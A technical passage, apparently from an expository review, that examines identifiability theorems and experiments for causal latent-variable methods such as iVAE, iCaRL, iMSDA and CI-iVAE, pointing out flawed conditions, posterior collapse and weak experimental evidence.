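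If x has no noise, a is a function of x, and the average of y given x is g(a) in every environment. Ordinary regression on unlimited data from one environment would therefore find the same function, which makes the guarantee less surprising than it sounds. ERM failed in the three-variable model even with unlimited data because z₂ is an effect of y and so carries information about the noise in y. LaCIM and CSG have no arrow from y to any latent, so they exclude spurious features that mislead ERM even with unlimited data, but cover those that mislead it when data are limited.

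CSG does add something when x leaves a uncertain. A scrawled digit may be a 3 or a 5, and the better guess depends on how common each is, which can change between environments. Liu and colleagues bound the resulting error. To leading order, the squared gap between the learned predictor and the best one for the new environment is at most

σ⁴ · B · (average squared slope of the log-ratio of the new prior to the old one)

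where σ² is the variance of the noise in x, and B depends on how steep g and the inverse of f are. Let x = a + noise with σ² = 0.1, let y = a, and let a have mean 0 in training and mean 3 in the new environment, with variance 1 in both. The learned predictor is x/1.1 and the best one is (x + 0.3)/1.1. They differ by 0.27, so the squared gap is 0.074, and the bound gives 0.09.

Unlabeled observations from the new environment can close this gap. Once we know f and the noise distribution, we can recover the new prior by deconvolving the distribution of x there, and Liu and colleagues prove that the predictions are then exact. In the earlier example with y = z₁ + noise and x = z₁ + noise, the right factor for x was 0.5 or 0.8 depending on the variance of z₁, and we can tell which from the variance of x. iCaRL doesn't use such data, and its search through the decoder doesn't account for the new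 prior.

### Sorting latents by whether they change

In *domain adaptation*, a learner has labeled data from the training environments and unlabeled data from the environment where it will make predictions. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for this setting called iMSDA. In its model, a contains the latents whose distribution is the same in every environment, b contains the others, and all latents are independent given the environment.

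iMSDA keeps b for prediction. Each changing latent is an environment-specific monotonic function of a base latent with a fixed distribution, and y depends on a and the base latents. If the function is increasing, the base latent amounts to the rank of the latent within its own environment. Suppose that b is brightness and that one country's pictures are darker overall. iMSDA then uses how bright a picture is compared with others from the same country.

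Kong and colleagues criticize iCaRL for discarding changing latents that are relevant to y. The criticism is fair when a latent's rank within its environment has the same relation to y in every environment, but this condition fails in the three-variable model. With v₁ = v₂ = 10, the correlation between z₂ and y falls from 0.98 to 0.41 when v₃ rises from 1 to 100, and no monotonic rescaling of z₂ can restore it. Their method, iMSDA, also assumes that label proportions are the same in every environment.

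The identification of b relies on the same subtraction of log-densities as the iVAE proof, here between environment e and a reference environment e₀. Besides the volume factor, the density of a now cancels, which leaves

d_e(b) = log p(b | e) − log p(b | e₀)

A second model that fits equally well must give the same log-density difference at every x, so d_e(b) = d̃_e(b̃). If b is a single Gaussian latent with variance 1, and its mean is 0 in one environment and 2 in the other, then d_e(b) = 2b − 2, so two environments are enough to determine b. With n_b changing latents, n_b differences with linearly independent gradients are enough to show that b depends on b̃ alone.

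This is essentially Theorem 1 of Li, Cai and colleagues (2023) in *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, and it requires n_b + 1 environments. iMSDA's theorem requires 2n_b + 1 because it uses the curvatures of the log-densities as well as their slopes to separate the changing latents from each other. Li and colleagues overstate iMSDA's requirement as 2n + 1, where n is the total number of latents. The new environment counts toward the number required, since the argument uses only x.

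Kong and colleagues use four changing latents on two image benchmarks that have four environments each, including the new one. With four changing latents, their theorem requires nine environments, and even the block version requires five, one more than the benchmarks have.

### A variability condition that always fails

Because the density of a cancels, the argument does not constrain a, and the recovered version of a may depend on parts of b. For example, suppose a is a pair of independent standard Gaussians, and rotate it by an angle equal to a changing latent b. As with the fixed rotations earlier, the rotated pair ã is still standard Gaussian for every value of b, and the mixing function can undo the rotation. Data from any number of environments therefore cannot distinguish ã from a, even though ã₁ = a₁·cos b − a₂·sin b depends on b.

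To exclude such cases, Kong and colleagues add a condition called *domain variability*. If a set of latent values has positive probability in every environment and isn't defined by a alone, at least two environments must give it different probabilities. The turned pair violates this condition because the set where ã₁ > 0 involves b and has probability ½ in every environment.

Every other model of this kind also violates the condition. A counterexample can be built from two different regions of a-space with equal probability, such as a₁ above its median and a₁ below it. The set of all latent values with a₁ above its median when b > 0, and below it when b ≤ 0, depends on b. But a is independent of b given the environment, and its distribution never changes, so the probability of the set is ½·P(b > 0) + ½·P(b ≤ 0) = ½ in every environment. The condition therefore excludes the rotation, but it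 also excludes everything else, so the theorem on the stable block covers no model.

Kong and colleagues argue that a set is very unlikely to have the same probability in every environment when there are many environments that differ enough. That would be plausible for a set chosen at random, but the independence of a and b guarantees that some sets do have the same probability in every environment, however many there are.

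The conclusion can still hold in special cases, such as when a is a single latent. The recovered ã must then be a monotonic function of a for each value of b. Only one increasing function turns one given distribution into another, and the function can't switch between increasing and decreasing as b varies smoothly. The function is therefore the same for every b, so ã doesn't depend on b.

Kong and colleagues' simulation draws its two stable latents from a standard Gaussian, which is the rotation case. With nine environments, their method still recovered the stable block fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. The data can't rule out the rotated version, so this result must reflect which solutions their training tends to find. They also write the variance of the two changing latents as a single number per environment. If this means that both latents share the same variance, they can be rotated by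 a fixed angle without detection, so the theorem on b doesn't apply to the simulation either.

### Four blocks and two kinds of side information

Li and colleagues let the label as well as the environment affect the latents. Their method, SIG, has four blocks, which they illustrate with drawings and photographs of everyday objects:

| Block | Depends on environment | Depends on label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
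| Style | Yes | No | Sketch or infographic |
| Texture | Yes | Yes | The digits on a clock |
| Meaning | No | Yes | What makes a teapot a teapot |
| Background | No | No | Scenery common to all |

The latents are independent given y and e. This assumption is more natural here than in iCaRL because the label causes the latents, so conditioning on it can't induce dependence between them. The label proportions may also change between environments.

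The proof applies the cancellation argument repeatedly. With the label fixed and the environment changing, only style and texture change, so the true style and texture depend only on the recovered style and texture. With the environment fixed and the label changing, the true texture and meaning depend only on the recovered texture and meaning. Texture appears in both results, so it depends on the recovered texture alone. Meaning may still be mixed with texture, but the two together are separate from style and background, and they are all that one needs to predict y.

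The theorem requires one more label-environment pair than there are style, texture and meaning latents in total, but having that many pairs isn't sufficient. The distribution of the meaning latents depends only on the label, so C labels give at most C − 1 independent differences for them. A data set of cats and dogs therefore supports just one meaning latent, no matter how many environments it has. Similarly, there must be fewer style latents than environments.

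Li and colleagues reuse iMSDA's variability condition, adapted to label-environment pairs, to separate the background block. The adapted condition fails for the same reason, but a method that only predicts y does not need this separation.

| Model | Side information | Number required | What the assumptions actually secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaCIM | Environment, with a hidden confounder | m ≥ R and mR ≥ K + 1 | The causal block, and each latent |
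| CSG | None | One environment | The causal block |
| iMSDA | Environment | 2n_b + 1 environments | Each changing latent, but not the stable block |
| SIG | Label and environment | One more pair than latents that change | Texture, and the label-related latents as a whole |

### Whether the leftover ambiguity hurts prediction

A predictor doesn't need a itself if it can compute the evidence that a provides about y. Let y be 0 or 1, and let Ψ be an invertible map of the latents that preserves their distribution given y and e for every training pair. No training data can distinguish z from Ψ(z). The change-of-variables formula gives

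p(z | y, e) = p(Ψ(z) | y, e) · |det Ψ′(z)|

The volume factor on the right is the same for both labels, so subtracting the two equations cancels it and gives r_e(Ψ(z)) = r_e(z), where r_e(z) = log p(z | y = 1, e) − log p(z | y = 0, e). This r_e(z) is the log-odds of the label given z, minus a constant that depends on how common each label is in environment e. A classifier that uses all the latents is therefore unaffected by Ψ in every training environment.

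A stable predictor should use only the part of this evidence that stays the same across environments. If a and b are independent given y and e, the log-odds are the sum r_e(z) = g(a) + h_e(b), where g is now the stable part and h_e changes between environments. We want to know whether g(ã) = g(a), where ã is the first block of Ψ(z).

Suppose that a and b are single Gaussian latents with variance 1, and that both have mean 1 when y = 1 and mean −1 when y = 0, in every training environment. Swapping them preserves all the distributions. The supposedly stable predictor may then use b, and it fails when the relation between b and y changes. But suppose that the variance of b is 1 in one training environment and ½ in another. Then h₁(b) = 2b and h₂(b) = 4b, and

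2r₁ − r₂ = 2g(a) + 4b − g(a) − 4b = g(a)

Ψ preserves r₁ and r₂, so it preserves g. The same argument works whenever some weights that add up to one cancel the changing parts h_e. If each h_e is linear in n_b changing latents, this generally takes n_b + 1 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold, E > S, for IRM with linear mixing, but here f can be nonlinear. With only n_b environments, their counterexample still applies, and no such weights cancel its spurious projection.

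A fitted model may also have different priors from the true ones. Suppose that the distribution of a given y is the same in every environment and that n_b + 1 environments differ enough to make b̃ a function of b alone. The two models give the same log-odds at every x, so

g̃(ã) − g(a) = h_e(b) − h̃_e(b̃)

The right-hand side depends only on b, so we write it as k(b). Given y and e, g(a) is independent of b in the true model, and g̃(ã) is independent of b̃, and therefore of b, in the fitted model. Since k(b) is the difference of two quantities that are uncorrelated with it, its variance is zero and it must be constant. The fit therefore determines the stable part of the log-odds even if ã contains b.

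For example, let a be two Gaussian latents, each with mean zero and with variance 1 when y = 0 and 4 when y = 1. Rotating the pair by an angle that depends on b still preserves every distribution. It also preserves the stable log-odds, 0.375·(a₁² + a₂²) − 1.39, because they depend only on the distance from the origin. A predictor that uses the whole block would therefore be right, but a method that tests or selects single coordinates, as iCaRL does, would be working with mixtures of a and b.

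These arguments need the blocks to be independent given the label and the environment. If dogs of one breed appear mostly on snow, the breed and the scene remain dependent even among pictures labeled "dog". The log-odds then generally contain terms that involve a and b together, so there is no separate stable part to recover.

The arguments also require labeled data at the values b takes in the new environment. Suppose that a is a pair of independent standard Gaussians, that y records whether a₁ is positive, and that b lies near 0 in the labeled training environments and near 5 in the new one. A fitted model could leave a unrotated near b = 0 and rotate it by 90 degrees near b = 5. It would match every label in the training environments and the distribution of x in every environment, including the new one. In the new environment, however, ã₁ would equal −a₂, which is independent of y, so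 the classifier would do no better than chance. As with iCaRL's decoder, full support for b would help only with unlimited data, and unlabeled data from the new environment can't replace the missing labels.

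## Training the model on finite data with inexact assumptions

Every guarantee so far assumes that the learned model matches the data distribution exactly, but a trained model only approximates it. How well the trained model still recovers the features depends on what training optimizes and how much the environments differ.

### The lower bound and the score-matching term

For a data point x with label-environment pair u, iVAE maximizes

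(average of log p(x | z) over z drawn from q(z | x, u)) − KL(q(z | x, u) ‖ p(z | u))

Here q is the encoder's distribution over the latents. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of two densities, which is zero only if they are equal. The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct x from the latents, and the second penalizes an encoder that departs from the prior. The same quantity equals

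log p(x | u) − KL(q(z | x, u) ‖ p(z | x, u))

so the bound falls short of the log-likelihood by exactly the encoder's error in approximating the true posterior.

Khemakhem and colleagues also show that when x has no noise, the average log-likelihood is −TC(z | u) − H(x | u). The total correlation, TC, measures how far the recovered latents are from being independent given u, and H(x | u) is fixed by the data. Maximizing the likelihood therefore makes the latents as independent as possible within each label-environment pair.

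All of this requires a prior that integrates to one, which is why Khemakhem and colleagues use Gaussians in practice. Since NF-iVAE's prior has no formula for Z(u), Lu and colleagues split the training. The lower bound trains the decoder and the encoder while the prior stays frozen, so log Z(u) is a constant that doesn't affect the gradients. A second objective trains the prior while the encoder stays frozen, by minimizing the average of

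‖∇ log q(z | x, u) − ∇ log p(z | u)‖²

This is the score-matching step, and Z(u) drops out because the slopes are taken with respect to z. The best prior has the same slopes as the average of the encoder's distributions over all x with the same u. Maximizing the lower bound over the prior would have the same target, so the two criteria give different priors only if the prior family doesn't contain that average.

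Besides avoiding Z(u), blocking the gradients keeps the score-matching term from pushing the encoder toward ignoring x. At the true parameters, the two slopes differ by ∇ log p(x | z), which is zero only if x contains no information about z. If x = z + noise with a noise variance of 0.1, the score-matching term is 10 at the true parameters, but an encoder that copies the prior reduces it to 0.

Lu and colleagues also suggest a shortcut, which uses integration by parts to rewrite the expression above in terms of second derivatives of log p(z | u). It doesn't suit their prior. The identifiability proof relies on a ReLU network's second derivatives being zero away from its creases, but integration by parts gives the right answer only if it includes the creases' contribution. For example, if the only statistic is |z|, which two ReLUs can compute, a program that evaluates the second derivative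 as zero would find that the best weight on |z| is zero, whatever the data. The original expression avoids this problem because it needs only first derivatives.

### What the consistency theorems suppose

Khemakhem and colleagues' consistency theorem has a short proof, which assumes infinite data and an encoder family that contains the true posterior. At the true parameters, the bound can then equal the log-likelihood. At any other parameters, the bound is at most the log-likelihood, which is at most its value at the true parameters. Any global maximum of the bound must therefore match the data distribution exactly, so the identifiability theorem applies.

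Lu and colleagues state the corresponding theorem for NF-iVAE, with the added condition that q is positive everywhere. The theorem assumes that one maximizes the combined objective over all the parameters. But training with blocked gradients doesn't maximize any single function, and without blocking, the score-matching term favors an encoder that copies the prior. At the true parameters, each part of the training is still at its optimum given the other, but this weaker result doesn't show that training reaches those parameters, or that no others have the same property.

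The condition on the encoder fails in ordinary use. Khemakhem and colleagues' encoder outputs a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, so it treats the latents as independent given x and u, but in the true posterior they are often dependent. Suppose that raising z₁ by one unit moves x by a vector of length one, that raising z₂ by one unit moves x by another vector of length one, and that the two vectors are 60 degrees apart. With little noise, the latents have a correlation of −0.5 given x, and the best diagonal encoder leaves the bound 0.144 below the log-likelihood at every data point.

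If we rotate the latents by 45 degrees, the new arrows are perpendicular and the gap disappears. The rotated latents are wrong, but the bound penalizes them only through their lower likelihood. Take three label-environment pairs in which the variances of the latents are (1, 1), (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1). Rotation then lowers the log-likelihood by 0.0008 per data point but removes a gap of 0.144, so maximizing the bound gives the wrong latents even with infinite data and a perfect optimizer. The larger variance would have to be almost 4 instead of 1.1 before the bound was higher for the true latents than for the rotated ones.

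A more flexible encoder would remove this bias. An invertible network for f without observation noise, which Khemakhem and colleagues mention as an alternative, would also remove it. One can then compute the likelihood directly, but the network needs as many latents as observed coordinates.

### An encoder that copies the prior

The second term of the bound is smallest when the encoder ignores x and returns the prior for u. *Covariate-informed Representation Learning to Prevent Posterior Collapse of iVAE* (Kim, Liu and Wei, 2022) defines an iVAE as collapsed if q(z | x, u) = p(z | u) at every training point. It proves that, for any iVAE satisfying two regularity conditions, some collapsed model has a lower loss if the variance of the observation noise is large enough.

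This can't mean that collapse beats the true model in the setting of the consistency theorem, where no loss is lower than the loss at the truth. It matters when the model is wrong or the data are few. Suppose x = z + noise, where within each u the latent has variance 1 and the noise 0.1, but someone fixes the model's noise variance at 2. Every model then gives x a variance of at least 2 within each u, when the right value is 1.1. The best fit shrinks the latent's variance toward zero, which leaves a latent that records only the mean for each u. Here collapse is the global optimum. (Khemakhem and colleagues chose a small noise variance in their simulations.)

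For iCaRL, a collapse would be hard to notice in training. In a collapsed model, the encoder's mean, which serves as the estimate of the latents, depends only on the label y and the environment e. A predictor trained on it can recover y from what amounts to a copy of y, without learning anything about x. The independence tests might not reveal the collapse either, because a collapsed latent would look the same as a kind that Lu and colleagues anticipate, one that is independent of all the others given y and e. They suppose that such a latent is probably a deterministic function of y, and suggest a method for finding the direction of causation in that case.

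Kim and colleagues' remedy uses a second encoder, q(z | x), which doesn't receive u. It can't copy a prior that depends on u, but a bound based on it alone always stays below the log-likelihood. They therefore use the mixture

α·q(z | x) + (1 − α)·q(z | x, u)

and choose α between 0 and 1 separately for each data point, so as to make the bound as high as possible. Since α = 0 gives the original bound, the new one is never lower. Computing it takes about twice as long. They call the result CI-iVAE, and compared it with iVAE on three simulated data sets, with 20 runs each and the same networks for both methods.

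| Shape of the latents | MCC, iVAE | MCC, CI-iVAE | Log-likelihood, iVAE | Log-likelihood, CI-iVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0.74 | 0.89 | −131.8 | −111.3 |
| Quadratic | 0.55 | 0.85 | −105.4 | −101.0 |
| Two circles | 0.62 | 0.83 | −115.0 | −102.9 |

MCC is the mean correlation coefficient, reported here for the encoder that receives u. On the two circles, iVAE's encoder that doesn't receive u reached 0.82, and CI-iVAE's 0.83 was not significantly better. This fits the diagnosis, since the information about x was present but the prior for u outweighed it.

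They also trained both methods on brain scans of adolescents, with age, sex, puberty level and a behavior score as u, and then predicted these four from the latents of new scans. A classifier for sex had an error rate of 47.9% with iVAE's latents, which is close to guessing. The error rate was 8.6% with CI-iVAE's latents and 10.5% with the raw measurements.

The guarantee against collapse applies only where the best α is above zero. If the decoder ignores the latents and q(z | x, u) equals the prior, mixing in anything else only adds to the KL term, so the best α is zero and the objective is the original one. The method therefore does not rule out the fully collapsed model, and it can help only while the decoder still uses the latents.

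The other gap arises when the label can be read from x. In Kim and colleagues' model, Gaussian noise makes every x possible under every u, so q(z | x) can't match the prior exactly. But if the digits are legible, an encoder could infer the class from the image and return that class's prior almost perfectly. Their measure for images of characters and clothing wouldn't detect this. It divides the spread of the latents within classes by their total spread, and lower is better (0.41 against iVAE's 0.55 on the characters), so an encoder that returned a single point per class would get zero, the best possible score. The simulations are better evidence because their true latents are known.

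### The wrong number of latents and unfinished training

Extra latents can collapse harmlessly, meaning that the decoder ignores them and the encoder returns their prior, so they add nothing to the KL term. This explains why the bound in Khemakhem and colleagues' simulation leveled off near the true number of latents. Extra latents are harmful when the decoder uses them, because it can then spread one true latent over several.

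A model with too few latents keeps whatever accounts for most of the variation in x. In the example with two arrows 60 degrees apart, a model with a single latent would recover roughly z₁ + z₂, which is neither of the true latents.

NF-iVAE makes this choice harder because its bound contains the unknown log Z(u). This term is not a problem when training a single model, but it prevents comparison between models of different sizes.

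The simulations of Kim and colleagues also indicate how far from the optimum training can stop. Both methods fit the same family of densities, so the best log-likelihood they can reach on the sine data is at least −111.3 per point. iVAE's training ended about 20 below that. Part of this shortfall may come from the gap between the bound and the likelihood rather than from a local optimum, but it is far larger than the 0.0008 that separated the true latents from the rotated ones in the earlier example.

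### When the fit is close but not exact

The finite-sample analysis of contrastive methods doesn't apply directly to iVAE and NF-iVAE, because they maximize a bound on the likelihood instead of training a classifier. But one can follow the proof of the exact relation T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c and track the errors.

The first step removes the noise by dividing two Fourier transforms by the same factor. This preserves exact equality but magnifies small differences. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, a difference at wavelength 2s grows about 140 times, and one at wavelength s grows nearly 400 million times. Two models can therefore fit noisy data almost equally well and still differ in the fine detail of their noise-free densities. This matters less if the noise is small and the densities are known to be smooth.

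Now suppose that the noise-free log-densities of the true and the trained model differ by at most η, for every x and u. Subtracting the equation for the pivot u₀ leaves an error of at most 2η in each of the nk equations. Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ then gives

‖T(z) − A T̃(z̃) − c‖ ≤ 2η·√(nk) / σ_min(L)

where L is the matrix of differences in natural parameters and σ_min(L) is its smallest singular value, the least factor by which L stretches any vector. In words, the recovered statistics are a linear function of the true ones up to an error proportional to the misfit and inversely proportional to how strongly the environments vary in their weakest direction.

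Training controls the average misfit, not the worst one. Let ε be the largest KL divergence from the true to the learned density in any pair, and suppose that the density of x under the pivot is never more than M times its density under another pair. The average error over the pivot's data is then at most

nk·(1 + M)·(ε + √(2ε)) / σ_min(L)

For small ε the square root dominates, so guaranteeing a tenfold smaller error takes a fit that is a hundred times closer.

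Neither bound ensures that the model recovers the latents separately. The proof of separation differentiates the relation twice, and a small error can have large derivatives. The function 0.01·sin(100z) never exceeds 0.01, but its second derivative reaches 100. A guarantee that the latents are nearly separate would also have to limit how quickly the misfit can vary, for example by assuming that f and the learned networks are smooth. Separation is the most important part of the guarantee for a method that tests single latents for independence.

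### Environments that barely differ

The three pairs with variances (1, 1), (v, 1) and (1, v) illustrate the effect of a small σ_min(L). The identifiability theorem holds for every v other than 1, so in theory v = 1.01 works as well as v = 4. The table shows how they compare when the fit is inexact.

| v | σ_min(L) | Error in z₁² if a log-ratio is off by 0.01 | Likelihood lost per point if the latents are rotated by 45° | Points needed to favor the truth 20 to 1 |
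|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 76 |
| 1.1 | 0.045 | 0.22 | 0.0008 | 4,000 |
| 1.01 | 0.005 | 2.0 | 0.000008 | 360,000 |

The last column is optimistic because everything except the rotation is assumed to be known. The number of points needed grows with the inverse square of the difference in variance, so halving a small difference quadruples the data needed. At v = 1.01 the error in z₁² is twice its average value, so the recovered statistic gives almost no information about the true one.

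Finite data also limits how accurately we can estimate the variances. With 1,000 points per environment, as in the simulations by Lu and colleagues, a variance estimate is typically off by about 4.5%. A 1% change in variance is therefore too small to detect reliably, even if we observe the latents directly.

Large differences from the pivot don't help if they are all in nearly the same direction. Suppose the pivot has variances (1, 1) and the other two pairs have variances (2, 2) and (2, 1.92). Both differ strongly from the pivot but are nearly the same as each other, and σ_min(L) is again about 0.005. A hundred countries would have the same problem if their pictures were all brighter and more varied in the same proportions.

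When the prior is slightly wrong, the resulting error is also divided by σ_min(L). The earlier target with two causes has noise variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The base measure can absorb the z₁z₂ term in the first environment, which leaves 0.05·z₁z₂ in the second. This term has an average size of about 0.03 for latents with variance one. If the environments differ as much as they do for v = 4, the error in the recovered statistics is about 0.08, which may be tolerable. For v = 1.1 it is about 0.7.

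One cannot compute σ_min(L) for the true model because its natural parameters are unknown. But the bound also holds with the two models exchanged, and it then uses the trained model's matrix L̃, which one can read off its prior network. If the recovered latents are scaled to variance one, a very small σ_min(L̃) is a warning. The 45-degree rotation would produce such a value, because the rotated latents have the same variances under (v, 1) as under (1, v), so two columns of L̃ coincide. A large value is reassuring only if the fit is also close, and one cannot tell from the likelihood of a single trained model how much better another could have fitted.

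## What the experiments show

The error bounds for a trained model depend on quantities that nobody can measure, so we have to rely partly on experiments to find out how well these methods work. In a simulation, we know the true latents and can compare them with the recovered ones. With images, we mostly have to judge the methods by their predictions.

### Reading the mean correlation coefficient

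Most of the simulations use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute correlation between each true latent and the recovered latent matched to it. An MCC of 1 means perfect recovery up to order, shift and scale.

MCC values below 1 are harder to interpret, because a model that mixes the latents can score higher than one that separates them perfectly. If we rotate two independent latents with equal variance by an angle θ of up to 45 degrees, the MCC is cos θ. A rotation by 18 degrees therefore scores 0.95, although each recovered latent contains the other with a weight of 0.31. Even the worst rotation, which mixes the two equally, scores 0.71. A model that separates standard Gaussian latents perfectly but returns the cube of each, which is a harmless distortion, scores only 0.77.

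### Simulations with known latents

Khemakhem and colleagues simulated five latents whose distributions changed between 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, and mixed them with a neural network. With the segment number as u, iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE did much worse. They also compared iVAE with time-contrastive learning on 10 to 50 segments, and iVAE did slightly better.

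The simulated latents were independent within each segment and came from the family the model assumes, and the model had the right number of latents. The result shows that training can find the right solution when the assumptions hold. For five latents, the theorem requires 6 values of u if only the variances change and 11 if the means change too. Even the sweep over segments stays close to these numbers, so it doesn't test what happens when u takes far too few values, which is the normal situation with images.

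Lu and colleagues ran the corresponding test for dependent latents, with two causes of y and four environments. In this simulation, mentioned earlier, NF-iVAE recovered the latents while iVAE and ICE-BeeM failed. They report the MCC values only as plots. MCC suits this test because a factorized model that learned the sum and difference of two causes with equal variance would score about 0.71, well short of success.

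The simulation is the most direct evidence for the non-factorized prior, but it uses a single design with two latents. It may also fail to meet the conditions of the identifiability theorem. If y is the sum of the causes plus noise of fixed variance, four environments and the label together vary the natural parameters in only four independent directions. The separate statistics of two latents require all four, which leaves none for the outputs of the prior's neural network.

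### A regression that a constant would win

Lu and colleagues tested prediction on the three-variable model, in which z₁ causes y and y causes z₂. They fixed v₁ at 1 and v₂ at 0, so only the noise in z₂ changes between environments. Its level is 0.2 and 2 in the two training environments and 100 in the test environment, with 1,000 samples in each. The observation x is either the pair of latents itself or ten coordinates computed from the pair by a random linear function or a random neural network.

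The table gives the mean squared error in the test environment. The last row is not in the paper but follows from the equations. The target y equals z₁, which has variance 1, so a predictor that always returns the mean has an expected error of 1.

| Predictor | x is the latents | Linear mixing | Nonlinear mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 220.79 |
| IRM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 149.60 |
| iCaRL | about 1.00 | about 1.00 | 28.16 |
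| Always the mean of y | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With nonlinear mixing, iCaRL has the smallest error of the trained methods, but its error is still 28 times that of a predictor that doesn't use x. Two variants of IRM based on game theory have far larger errors than iCaRL, about 781 and 360,000.

This comparison depends on the scale of y. Multiplying y by 10 before training would raise the error of always predicting the mean to 100, and 28.16 would then be respectable. The appendices of Lu and colleagues, which describe the data and the networks, mention no such rescaling. The first two columns also suggest that y was not rescaled, because an error of 1.00 is what a constant predictor gets when y has variance 1.

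In those two columns, ERM and IRM predict y exactly, while iCaRL's error of 1.00 is no better than guessing the mean. Lu and colleagues call iCaRL "only comparable with ERM and IRM" in these cases, and suggest that recovering the latents up to a nonlinear transformation makes an easy linear problem harder. A separate invertible transformation of z₁ shouldn't cause this error, since y is still a function of the transformed latent and a flexible predictor can learn it. In an earlier version of the paper, iCaRL's error was 0.01 in training and 1.00 in the test environment when x was the latents themselves. The leak described earlier, in which the encoder receives y in training and passes it on to the latents, would produce such a gap, though other faults could too.

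ERM does so well in the linear cases because z₂ doesn't improve its predictions once it uses z₁. The formulas for the three-variable model give best weights of 1 on z₁ and 0 on z₂ when y has no noise of its own. In the version by Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise in y had a variance of 10 or 20, which is why z₂ was so useful for predicting y. Without that noise, the linear cases don't test whether a method avoids spurious features.

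The nonlinear case mainly tests extrapolation. ERM and IRM fit its training data well, with errors of 0.06 and 0.08. But if the noise levels are standard deviations, as the paper calls them, z₂ has a standard deviation of about 1.7 in the pooled training data and 100 in the test environment, so most test points lie far outside the range of the training data.

With a shift this large, a tiny mistake in recovering z₁ leads to a large prediction error. Suppose the recovered cause is z₁·cos θ + z₂·sin θ. Both latents have variance 1 in training, and the standard deviation of z₂ then rises to 100. A weight of only 0.053 on z₂ is enough to produce an error of 28.16, even though the recovered cause would have had a correlation of 0.9986 with the true one in training. Even a correlation of 0.9999 would leave an error of about 2. So iCaRL may have recovered the latents very well by the standard of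 the MCC and still predicted worse than a constant. A high MCC is therefore little evidence of accurate prediction under a strong shift.

### Where this simulation departs from the theory

The regression is also a poor test of the theorems because it breaks several of their conditions. Given y, the latent z₁ can take only one value, so its conditional prior has no density and its natural parameters, μ/v and −1/(2v), would have to be infinite.

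The prior that Lu and colleagues fitted doesn't match the data either. Their network for the natural parameters has two outputs in this task, but two latents with the statistics z and z² need four. In the earlier version, the two outputs were log-variances and the prior's mean was fixed at zero for every label-environment pair, whereas both true latents have mean y given y. The only function of z₁ alone that averages to zero at every value of y is zero everywhere, so no rescaling or nonlinear transformation of z₁ can match this prior.

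The mixing function may not be injective. It is a random network with one hidden layer of six ReLUs, and both latents are recoverable at a given point only if at least two of the ReLUs are active there. If the weights are drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero, there is a 75% chance that at most one ReLU is active in some direction far from the origin, so that different latents give the same x. The test environment stretches the data along the z₂ axis, and the chance that this happens in one direction or the other along that axis is 22%. When it does, no method can recover z₁ from about half of the test observations.

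The comparison with an ordinary VAE supports the use of side information. In the earlier version, which used iVAE with its factorized prior, iCaRL had a test error of 30.38, with a standard deviation of 3.67 over ten runs. With an ordinary VAE in the first step, the error was 1,174.96, with a standard deviation larger than the error. The later version's error was 28.16, but the improvement is smaller than the spread between runs. It also isn't evidence for the non-factorized prior, since this model has one cause and the later version leaves the neural network out of its prior in this experiment.

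### An attempt to reproduce iCaRL

Alexandru worked from the conference version of the paper, *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* by Lu, Wu and colleagues. He used the same simulated model and adapted a public implementation of iVAE, keeping its default settings. He obtained an MCC above 0.9, but the causal graphs he built from the recovered latents varied from one trained network to the next.

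The MCC is weaker evidence of recovery than it appears, because the true latents are correlated. If we pool the two training environments and treat the noise levels as standard deviations, the correlation between z₁ and z₂ is 0.58. A model that returned z₂ for both latents would then score 0.79.

It is also unclear why the recovery worked, since the iVAE theorem doesn't explain it. Alexandru used only the environment as side information, not the label-environment pair. The latent z₁ has the same distribution in every environment, so the environment carries no information about it, and z₁ and z₂ are dependent given the environment.

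The simulation probably also contributes to the unstable graphs. When y equals z₁, z₂ is independent of either one given the other. The PC algorithm removes the link between two variables whenever conditioning on a third makes them independent, so it can remove either link to z₂, or both, depending on small errors in the recovered latents. If the latents are still slightly mixed, neither independence holds exactly and every link may remain, which would look like the graph in which everything causes everything. A simulation with some noise in y would be a fairer test of the second step.

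Alexandru also tried dSprites, a collection of 64 × 64 images of a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. Each image combines a shape with one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions. He kept the images with the shape in the bottom-right corner for testing and used the shape as side information. Training didn't converge, and he suspects a mistake in his adaptation of the code.

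A correct implementation would have had no guarantee either. dSprites contains every combination of its factors, so size, orientation and position have the same distribution for squares, ellipses and hearts. The natural parameters of these factors therefore don't change with u, and the theorem gives no way to tell the factors apart. Leaving out the corner doesn't help, because it is missing for all three shapes. The omission also makes the two position coordinates dependent on each other in the training images.

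He didn't test the prediction step. He suggested comparing the complete method with its competitors on DomainBed, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz's benchmark suite for out-of-distribution generalization.

### Colored digits and clothes

Colored MNIST, designed by Arjovsky and colleagues, consists of handwritten digits with artificial colors. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but the designers flip a random quarter of the labels. They color each digit red or green so that the color agrees with the final label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and only 10% in the test environment. A classifier that recognizes every digit and ignores color is right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule based on color alone is right for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Colored Fashion MNIST uses the same design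 with pictures of footwear and clothing.

This fits the causal pattern that iCaRL assumes. The digit's shape causes the label, the label causes the color, and only the label's effect on the color changes between environments.

Nobody knows the true latents of these images, so Lu and colleagues trained the model several times and computed the MCC between the latents of different runs. Low agreement would show that some runs were wrong, since at most one of two clearly different solutions can be right. High agreement would not show that the runs were correct, because it has many possible explanations. Principal component analysis returns the same components every time one runs it on the same data, but this is not evidence that the components are causes. Agreement would also be high if the encoder ignored the image and copied the label into its latents, or if the diagonal encoders in all the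 runs were biased toward the same rotation.

The theorem can't explain the agreement in this case. It requires 66 label-environment pairs for the prior used, which has 10 latents and 45 network outputs, but two labels and two training environments give only 4.

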